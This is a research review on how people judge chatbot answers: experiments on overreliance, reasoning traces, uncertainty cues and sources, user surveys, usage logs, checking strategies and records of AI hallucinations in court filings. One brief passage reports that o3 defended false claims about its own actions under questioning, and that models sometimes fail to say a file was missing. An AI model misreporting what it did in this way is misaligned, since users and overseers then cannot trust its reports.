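| Original | 85 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 6% | 7.6% |
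| Suspicious | 68 of 90 | 5.6 of 10 (on average) | 56% | 24% | 7.6% |
| Discerning | 87 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3% | 3.3% |

Users who become more suspicious of every answer accept fewer wrong ones (less overreliance) but reject more right ones (more underreliance). The answers they still accept are no more likely to be right, because they reject right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones reduces both overreliance and underreliance.

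A single score for correct judgements can hide all this. The original user judges 88 answers correctly (85 accepted and 3 rejected), but someone who accepted everything would score 90. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made half of the answers wrong so that someone who accepted everything would score only 50%. Other experimenters do the same.

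### Confidence, length and manner

In some experiments, people estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right, and their estimates can be compared with the model's own confidence. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 participants to judge 40 answers each from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The questions came from the exam benchmark MMLU or from TriviaQA, and participants saw the model's explanation but not the probability it assigned to its answer.

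In the first experiment, the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations barely conveyed. On the exam questions, people erred mainly by being too confident in the model.

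The second experiment varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of about 24 to 34 words. Short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

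Knowing the subject may not be enough protection. A 2026 experiment at Radboud University varied both fluency and hallucination in chats about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most readers missed the errors, although they had passed a quiz on the subject. (A reader can know the books well without knowing the particular detail that the chatbot gets wrong.)

A chatbot's manner also affects how people judge its answers, but the effect varies between studies. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which a warm manner made people agree more often with wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar result from Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational their chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when it was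 "ridiculously wrong". But *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) reports that a polite chatbot made participants less susceptible to hallucinations during a difficult quiz. These results can all be right, because warmth, chattiness and politeness are different things, but they don't support a general rule that brusque chatbots are safer.

### Expressions of doubt

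People rely much less on a model's answer when the model says it is unsure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often participants relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was 68% for "I would answer it's", so people treat an answer with no stated confidence as a fairly confident one. The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

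Expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear on answers that are likely to be wrong, and they help most when readers can check another source. Steyvers and colleagues simulated well-placed doubt by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' confidence was then better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with. Across the exam experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

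The exact wording of doubt seems to matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants answered medical questions with a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect.

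A confidence score is more precise than a phrase, but as with a phrase, readers can't use even a correct score to tell which of the answers given that score are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, using an older kind of AI system, in which scores calibrated people's trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

Highlighting uncertain passages could direct readers to the sentences most likely to be wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, reviewed several studies of highlighting and verbal hedges and concluded that some kinds of uncertainty information help and others don't. This is unsurprising, since a highlight's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate behind it.

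### Explanations and sources

In an experiment from the same paper, Kim and colleagues gave 308 participants eight yes-or-no factual questions, each with a response from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

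| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible.

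Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. If acceptance rates stayed as they are in the table, sources alone would lead to more correct final answers than sources with an explanation when the model is right less than about 57% of the time. For a more accurate model, including the explanation would do better.

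Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may also click more, so the sources don't necessarily account for the whole gap.

Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the Theta experiment didn't test the effect of bad links. The models tested on *HalluHard* often cited real sources that didn't support their claims, and a link may make such a claim look more credible to readers who don't open it.

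Participants were also less likely to follow explanations that contradicted themselves, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants still followed the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident rather than by random assignment, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference.

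### Showing the model's reasoning

A reasoning trace might help a reader judge an answer even though it may not reflect what determined that answer. Palod and colleagues tested this by asking high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for them to solve but not too hard to follow. The participants were in five groups of about 25, and each group saw something different. The table shows how often each group judged an answer to be correct.

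| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. It therefore improved people's judgement overall but didn't help them catch wrong answers. The paper's abstract describes a broader effect, in which traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

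Participants were least likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw arguments for and against it, and Palod and colleagues recommend this format. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is thin because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The standard error of a difference between two groups is therefore about 7 points, nearly as large as the format's 7.3-point advantage over showing the answer alone.

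Participants also misjudged what they were reading. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full trace, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards.

Revealing the model's reasoning did more harm in an experiment where participants had information that the model lacked. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They first judged 20 candidates on education and experience, with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For another 20, they also had a score for personality, the factor that mattered most, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. Participants always made an initial decision before seeing the advice.

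When people had the personality score, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if its reasoning was hidden, 81.3% if they saw a brief version and 81.7% if they saw an extensive one. The score raised their accuracy by 18.2 points with the reasoning hidden, 16.2 points with the brief version and 15.0 points with the extensive one. The gains may have been smaller with reasoning shown partly because accuracy started higher, since the reasoning helped a little in the first round. The increase in agreement is harder to justify, because participants had good grounds to overrule the advice at that point.

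Displaying the reasoning made people accept more answers in both experiments, but neither experiment gives good evidence that it made them reject more wrong ones. The extra acceptance helped the exam participants because they had little other information, but it didn't help the hiring managers because they already had the most important fact.

Some kinds of error in a trace are easier for readers to find than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations and asked every participant whether the reasoning contained one.

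| Explanation | Participants who said it contained an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and they were also the most common fault in explanations by six models to which no errors had been added. A reader can see a contradiction in the text but has to work out that a step is missing. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound explanation.

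Park and colleagues also rewrote the explanations in different tones. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these averages are lower than the detection rates for the planted errors would suggest, so they seem to include sound explanations, where any reported error is a false alarm. Some of the effect could therefore reflect a general reluctance to object to confident text rather than a reduced ability to spot errors.

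The format of the reasoning may matter as well. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. With plain step-by-step solutions, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. With solutions that stated a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, though this format was the most popular.

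The samples are tiny, however. Each person judged one solution per format in this part of the study, so 7.7% is probably 2 people out of 26 and 19.2% is 5 out of 26. The difference in finding the faulty step is large enough to take seriously, but the difference in false alarms is only about three people.

All of these solutions were short, averaging about four steps. Real traces can run to thousands of words. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people complained that long traces were repetitive and hard to follow. Some stopped using the trace as evidence and checked the claims in a web browser.

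### Warnings and training

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest remedy, a warning, on 419 participants who read genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. The warning made people better at spotting the hallucinations and did not significantly lower their belief in the genuine answers. Because a warning applies to every answer equally, it could have only made people suspicious, but perhaps it led them to read more closely. It is unclear whether a warning would still do that after a user had seen it every day for a year.

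Other interventions have been less successful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared several ways of discouraging people from relying on a language model's advice. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, these reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, a result similar to that of the suspicious user in the first table.

Training can fail in the same way. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some high-school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then solved maths puzzles with its recommendations, half of which were wrong. Reading the text did not reduce their over-reliance on the wrong recommendations, but it did lead them to reject more of the correct ones. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a more successful intervention,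 which improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. The two results are compatible, because regulating one's use is a broader skill than rejecting wrong answers. They suggest that reading about a chatbot's weaknesses is a poor substitute for practice in finding them.

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had people solve logic problems from the US law-school admission test with an AI's help. Participants did better than people usually do without AI but overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which cites the experiment, calls this kind of gap between performance and self-assessment "metacognitive decoupling".

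This is a correlation, so people who know a lot about AI may be more confident for other reasons. The measure also differs from overreliance, because a person can misjudge their total score without accepting more wrong answers than others do. Still, the result counts against the assumption that AI experts will use AI most safely.

Tools for checking answers avoid some of these problems because they give the user new evidence. Liao and Sundar's results, as McVerry reports them, suggest that verification options can restore some scepticism towards a chatty chatbot. But getting people to use these tools is difficult. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants always checked and others never did, and the decision depended mainly on the person. Those who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate.

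### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in these experiments answered questions that somebody else had chosen, often because they were hard. People who choose their own questions may know the field well, or may be asking because they know nothing about it. Prior knowledge made a large difference in the exam experiment, where participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time when they said they already knew the solution, and 46.7% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. An average over questions chosen by others won't predict how well either kind of user judges answers.

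The stakes were also small. The exam participants earned an extra $0.25 for each correct judgement, and the hiring managers earned $0.075 for each correct decision. They had far less reason to check an answer than someone deciding whether to change the dose of a medicine, but more than someone settling an argument about a film.

Most of the experiments also stopped people from checking answers as they normally would. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the internet. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) had people correct a model's solutions to maths problems and excluded 36 participants who repeatedly copied text, to prevent the use of other tools. These restrictions help isolate the effect of an explanation, but they remove the most obvious defence against a false answer. Outside the laboratory, people can look things up, though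 Ryser and colleagues note that they rarely do so systematically.

People also click on sources more often when they are being watched. Before the Theta experiment, the same team had 16 people think aloud while they used ChatGPT, and these participants clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

In several of these experiments, half of the answers were wrong, and participants usually judged a few dozen at most, often without learning whether they had judged correctly. Current chatbots make far fewer errors on everyday questions. A session of eight questions can't show whether a person who uses a chatbot for months learns which subjects it gets wrong, or stops looking for errors because they seldom find any.

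## Surveys, interviews and usage records: how experienced users check

People who use chatbots every week choose their own questions and have months to learn where the answers go wrong. Researchers ask them what they do and analyse records of their conversations. But people may overstate how much they check, and the records leave out any checking they do outside the chat.

### What users say about trust and checking

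Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025, using ChatGPT as their example. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and nearly all respondents lived in Germany or Switzerland. About four in five used a language model at least once a week. Five people had never used one and answered no further questions, so the percentages below are of the other 187.

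Most participants (82%) knew that language models hallucinate, and 68% had noticed it themselves. Hallucinations had not changed the trust of 49%, while 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. The 49% seems to include some people who had never noticed a hallucination. Their trust wasn't necessarily high, since some had been sceptical from the start and only six people expressed unrestricted trust.

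Among respondents, 38% said they always verified what the model told them, 51% said it depended on the situation and 11% said they never did. Whether people checked often depended on how serious a mistake would be. One person trusted an answer completely when it was fine to be wrong, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. People checked material for university essays but not simple facts or general knowledge. Some of those who didn't check misunderstood how the tool works; one assumed that its information came from "valid Google sources".

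Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, ran a much larger survey, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it. This includes 24% who had done so "rarely" and 42% who answered somewhere between "sometimes" and "very often". People, including Ryser and colleagues, often wrongly quote the 66% as the share of employees who didn't check.

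That leaves 34% who said they had never relied on unevaluated output, close to the 38% in the smaller survey who said they always verified. The samples and wording differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. In both surveys, about a third of users claim to check every time, and most of the rest check some of the time. Gillespie and colleagues also asked about habits such as verifying accuracy and considering a tool's limitations. On average, 48% of employees said they did these things most of the time or always.

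Both surveys probably overstate how much users check. Gillespie and colleagues warn that even in an anonymous survey, people may under-report behaviour that makes them look careless. Some of Ryser's respondents said both that they always verified the output and that they accepted the model's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by the accounting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany checked AI-generated content. Their own respondents, many of them reached through a university, may be more careful than most.

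### How trust changes with use

To explain how people form such habits, Ryser and colleagues adapt a four-stage loop from Blöbaum's work on trust and the media. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a museum is open on Mondays. The person starts with a goal and an expectation of what the chatbot can do, decides whether to trust the answer, acts on it by going to the museum, and then evaluates the result. If the museum is closed, the person will expect less from the chatbot the next time they need opening hours. Earlier experience, knowledge of the subject, the risk and the stakes also influence the decision to trust.

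Ryser and colleagues add intuition to the loop, by which they mean a fast, unconscious judgement based on familiar patterns. One respondent checked answers that seemed strange and called this following "my gut instinct". The researchers recommend using intuition as a quick filter for plausibility, especially when checking isn't feasible.

The evidence for that advice is thin. Among respondents who had noticed hallucinations, 58% had recognized them by the poor quality of the content and only 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Because these figures cover only hallucinations that people noticed, the survey can't show how often a false answer raised no suspicion, or how often a true one did. Ryser and colleagues acknowledge that quick judgements can produce unwarranted confidence, which is a serious problem with text that is equally fluent whether true or false.

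The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show anyone's trust moving through the loop. It also affected the trust it was measuring, because the questionnaire included an example of a hallucination and at least two people lost trust on reading it. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and now wondered about giving it up. Some of the 31% who reported a significant loss of trust were therefore reacting to the survey rather than to their own experience.

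### What usage records show

Conversation records don't depend on users' memories or on how users want to appear. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used a model to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January. In 85.7% of them, people built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one and moving on. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely as users in the others to challenge Claude's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Some of this difference may be due to length, because longer conversations give users more chances to raise a challenge.

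People checked less when Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document, an app or some code, as it did in 12.3% of the conversations. They gave more instructions in these cases and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context.

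Anthropic offers three possible explanations and can't choose between them. A polished document may look as if it needs no further scrutiny. Users may also check in ways the records don't include, such as running the code or sending the draft to a colleague. And some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, contain few facts to check. Anthropic has had to ask people what they do with Claude's output afterwards, and it tested an automated interviewer on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists.

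A group at Stanford University analysed a later and larger set of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic's description of the project in *Enabling independent research*, over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Requests for legal and financial guidance were the most likely to be consequential. People usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it word for word. Adapting the output shows involvement, but a user can rewrite a paragraph without correcting a false date in it.

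### Experience with the tool and knowledge of the subject

"Experienced user" can mean someone who has used chatbots for a long time or someone who knows the subject of the question. These two kinds of experience have different effects.

In its March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The long-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points with further controls for country, model and type of use. Long-term users also revised their work with Claude more and were less likely to hand tasks over completely.

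Experienced users may have learned from practice, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the sample. Claude itself graded whether each conversation had succeeded, so if it invented a fact and neither the user nor the grader noticed, the conversation could count as a success.

Experience also changes how programmers supervise an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action, whereas experienced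 users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Neither figure measures how many errors users caught. Users must notice a problem before they interrupt, and a beginner may approve a step without reading it.

Knowledge of the task made a larger difference in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model rated each user's expertise at the task in hand. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts, if they know which rules the script must enforce. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

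The strictest measure, verified success, required evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The figures below compare sessions matched on type of work, value and subject.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
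| Failed with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

A coding background mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond the novice level, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough.

These results measure only indirectly how well users catch errors. The model's expertise ratings depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some of the link between expertise and recovering from trouble comes from how expertise was rated. Experts may also leave more evidence of success, for example by running more tests.

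One case separates the two kinds of experience more clearly. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April to summarize a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to Claude's summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication. The paper describes poetry workshops where community groups in Manchester and Bristol wrote about environmental change, and it has nothing to do with memory. Illingworth writes regularly about AI and knew how such tools fail, but says he couldn't have spotted the error from the summary alone if the paper had been somebody else's.

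On current evidence, knowledge of the subject is the better predictor of catching a false answer. This fits the laboratory results, in which people judged answers far better when they already knew the solution. But the knowledge has to cover the detail in question, since the readers who knew *The Lord of the Rings* still missed errors about it.

Knowing about AI probably does more to make people check its output than to help them spot errors unaided. In the Melbourne survey, AI literacy was the strongest predictor of how critically employees said they engaged with AI, while greater trust in AI predicted less critical engagement. Among employees with AI training, 53% said they engaged critically most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without it. Yet 63% of the trained employees also reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of the untrained, and differences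 in how often they used AI didn't fully explain the gap. These results could both hold if training makes people check more often and also rely on AI for more of their work. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie mention only the favourable finding that literacy and training go with more critical engagement and fewer errors.

### Checks and the evidence for them

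Opening the cited source is the check with the best support. Illingworth asks the model for the source of every figure and statement he intends to repeat, and for the exact sentence that supports it. He then opens the source himself, because the model can invent the sentence too. He estimates that this takes about two minutes for a figure, and perhaps ten if he reads around it.

It matters that he reads the passage, because when models used web search to answer HalluHard's research questions, most of their failed claims cited a real source that didn't support them. The date is also worth checking, since Copilot cited a real article from 2006 for a current vaccine trial.

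Illingworth says that he now almost never sees invented references and that the usual fault is a summary that claims more than its source, such as one that turns a correlation into a cause or a limitation into a main finding. He cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts, in which most of the ten models tested generalized more broadly than the originals. For 100 medical articles, summaries by three of the models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalizations. Claude models stayed close to the originals in that comparison, but one still invented the 27%.

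Asking the question again also catches many errors. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, asking twice removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, but when the two answers agreed, they were still wrong a quarter of the time. This error rate would be lower for everyday questions, but matching answers could still be wrong.

The second attempt should be in a new conversation, because a model's earlier answers are part of its input and mistakes can carry over. Arguing with the model in the same conversation can be a waste of time. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries, and PYMNTS's *AI Hallucinations Worry Users More Than Threat of Job Loss, Anthropic Says* quotes one of them, from Brazil, who had to take photographs to convince the AI that it was wrong. Repeating the original question is also better than asking whether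 the suspect answer is right, since chatbots did badly in the Stanford audit when a question contained a false detail. For a yes-or-no question, a user can also ask the reverse. This would expose a contradiction like Gemini 2.5 Flash's about the Ajay River, even to someone who knew nothing about the river.

Some users test a model on a subject they know. Monperrus (2026) did this systematically in *MonperrusBench* by asking roughly 30 models for his biography and counting the false statements. He is a computer scientist little known outside his field, so his biography is a harder test than a celebrity's.

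| Model | False statements |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 or more |

Such a test takes a few minutes and shows the user what a model's errors look like, but it doesn't rank models reliably. GPT-5.1 did worse than the versions before and after it, which could easily be chance with one question per model. The longest biography was also eight times the length of the shortest, and a model can avoid errors by writing less. The larger danger is applying the result to other subjects. A user who finds a model right about football may trust it on tax law, the kind of misplaced trust the *GPT-4 Technical Report* warned about.

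The errors in these biographies are good evidence for another habit, distrusting precise details about obscure things. The models gave Monperrus the wrong birth year, a hobby, several research groups that don't exist and a prestigious European grant he never won. Theory predicts such errors, because models are most likely to get a fact wrong when it seldom appears in their training text. Precision also wrongly reassures readers, since, as Illingworth observes, a figure like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". True answers are often just as precise, so a precise figure is a reason to look something up rather than reject it.

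Users can check code by running it. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, the fault HalluHard looks for, running that part of the program will usually expose it at once. Few other kinds of work have such an easy and independent check. But a program that runs may still do the wrong thing. The accountant in Anthropic's example catches a case that the script mishandles at the end of the month without producing an error message. A useful test therefore includes inputs whose correct outputs the user has worked out without the model's help.

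When the work depends on a document, the user has good reason to confirm that the model read it, since models don't always mention that a file was missing. Without a log of the files the model opened, the user can ask it to quote a passage near the end of the document and then search the document for that wording. Asking "Did you read the whole file?" is a much weaker check, since o3 defended false claims about its own actions when Transluce's researchers questioned it. Checking a quoted passage takes very little effort, though nobody seems to have measured how many errors it catches.

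### When a check is worth the time

Nobody can check everything, so it was sensible for some respondents to adjust their checking to the stakes. One of Ryser's respondents described checking more when an error would matter more, when the answer seemed less logical, and when they could rely less on their own knowledge.

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, *c* the cost of the check and *L* the loss that catching an error prevents. On average a check saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth doing when

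*L* > *c*/(*p* × *d*).

Suppose 4% of answers are wrong, and a check takes 6 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Then *c*/(*p* × *d*) is 6/(0.04 × 0.8), or 187.5 minutes. The check is worth it if an error would waste more than about three hours. The table gives this threshold for other error rates and for a two-minute check, still assuming the check catches 80% of errors.

| Chance that the answer is wrong | Two-minute check | Six-minute check |
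|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 4% | 1 hour | 3.1 hours |
| 30% | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |

The top row is close to the error rate OpenAI reported for single claims in everyday ChatGPT use, and the bottom row is close to the best average on HalluHard in early 2026. The same person might reasonably accept a recipe without checking it but look up every case in a legal memo.

*L* is an average over the error's possible consequences. A wrong date in a report may usually do no harm, but if it wastes 100 hours of work one time in 20, the average loss is 5 hours, which is enough to justify the six-minute check. Losses on that scale do happen. A German entrepreneur interviewed by Anthropic called hallucinations "a disaster" that had wasted many hours of work, and some professionals have faced sanctions for submitting output they hadn't checked. The calculation is hardly necessary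 for a drug dose or anything else that could injure someone, because the possible harm clearly justifies a check.

The formula also gives intuition a reasonable job. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a user has a bad feeling about 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate among the suspicious answers is 20%, so the six-minute check is worth it for any error that would cost more than 38 minutes. Among the 900 answers that seemed fine, 20 are still wrong. That is 2.2%, and the threshold there rises to 5.6 hours. A hunch is therefore a good reason to check something that one would otherwise let pass, but the absence of a hunch is no reason to skip an important check. (The 20 in 40 is invented for the example, and nobody has measured how good users' hunches are.)

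Further checks are worth less than the first. After one check that catches 80% of errors, the chance that an answer which passed is wrong falls from 4% to about 0.8%. A second six-minute check that caught 80% of the remaining errors would be worth doing only if an error would waste more than about 15 hours. It would also have to be a different kind of check, because repeating the first would tend to miss the same errors. If the first check wrongly flags 2% of correct answers, and each false alarm wastes half an hour, its threshold rises from three hours to about 3.4.

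### Errors that users never notice

Users are less likely to know *p* than any of the other numbers. Ryser and colleagues say that each turn of their loop increases a person's AI literacy, which should teach users *p*, but this requires the evaluation stage to reveal errors. The traveller who finds the museum closed learns that the answer was wrong, but someone who repeats a false statistic in a presentation may never find out. They will then remember the chatbot's answer as one that worked and trust the chatbot more, when the error should have lowered their trust.

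If a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user notices only 3 of the errors, the user will think that the error rate is 3%. With the six-minute check, the threshold would be a little over four hours at that rate, but it is 75 minutes at the true rate of 10%. In Ryser's survey, 18% of respondents said that they had never met a hallucination and 14% weren't sure. Without checking, users can't be sure that they haven't met one, and one of the unsure respondents wrote that they hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule it out.

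More careful users will also find more errors, so the people with the most complaints may not have the worst tools. Australian employees in the Melbourne survey may be an example. According to University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), 57% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, 9 points below the global figure, yet 59% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, compared with 56% globally. There is no consistent pattern, however, because both figures were below the global ones in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025), at 51% and 46%. People can also only report mistakes that somebody has discovered.

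Better models make this kind of learning harder. Illingworth says that people stop looking for mistakes when there are fewer of them. Users who check only the answers that look odd also learn nothing about the dangerous errors, which are in answers that look normal.

One remedy is to check a few answers at random, including some that seem obviously right, and keep a count of the errors. If 4% of answers are wrong and checking catches 80% of errors, a user who checks 50 random answers still has a 20% chance of finding nothing wrong. Finding no errors in 50 checks is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is below 4%. The user also has to restart the count when the company replaces the model.

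## Records of harm

Some errors that users miss come to light later, when a judge looks up a cited case or a customer asks for a promised refund. Records of these incidents can establish that a harm happens and how it comes about. They can't give its rate, because the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = uses of AI × share of uses that cause the harm × share of harms that somebody detects and records.

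Usually only the number on the left is available. The records also seldom show what would have happened without the chatbot. People got citations wrong long before chatbots existed, and some of those who relied on a false answer would have lost their case or their money anyway.

### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. It also includes some decisions where a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States because its court records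 are easier to get. The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

Willison (2025) noted 116 cases in late May 2025, 20 of them from that month. By early 2026 there were more than 150 a month, but the monthly number has fallen since.

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 154 |
| April to June | 435 | 145 |
| July to September | 376 | 125 |
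| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | 66 |

The most recent figures will rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. His total was 2,184 on 10 October, and he added 150 cases in the next six weeks. At most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were from earlier periods.

Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. That is plausible, and the improvement could be larger than it looks. If lawyers and litigants used AI for 20% more filings in the third quarter than in the first, and courts caught the same share of the errors, the 19% fall in cases would mean that errors per AI-assisted filing fell by 32%. But courts may also be catching a smaller share of the errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who attributed invented quotations to real cases. When he learned that the quotations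 didn't exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. A judge who checked only whether the cases existed would have missed the error.

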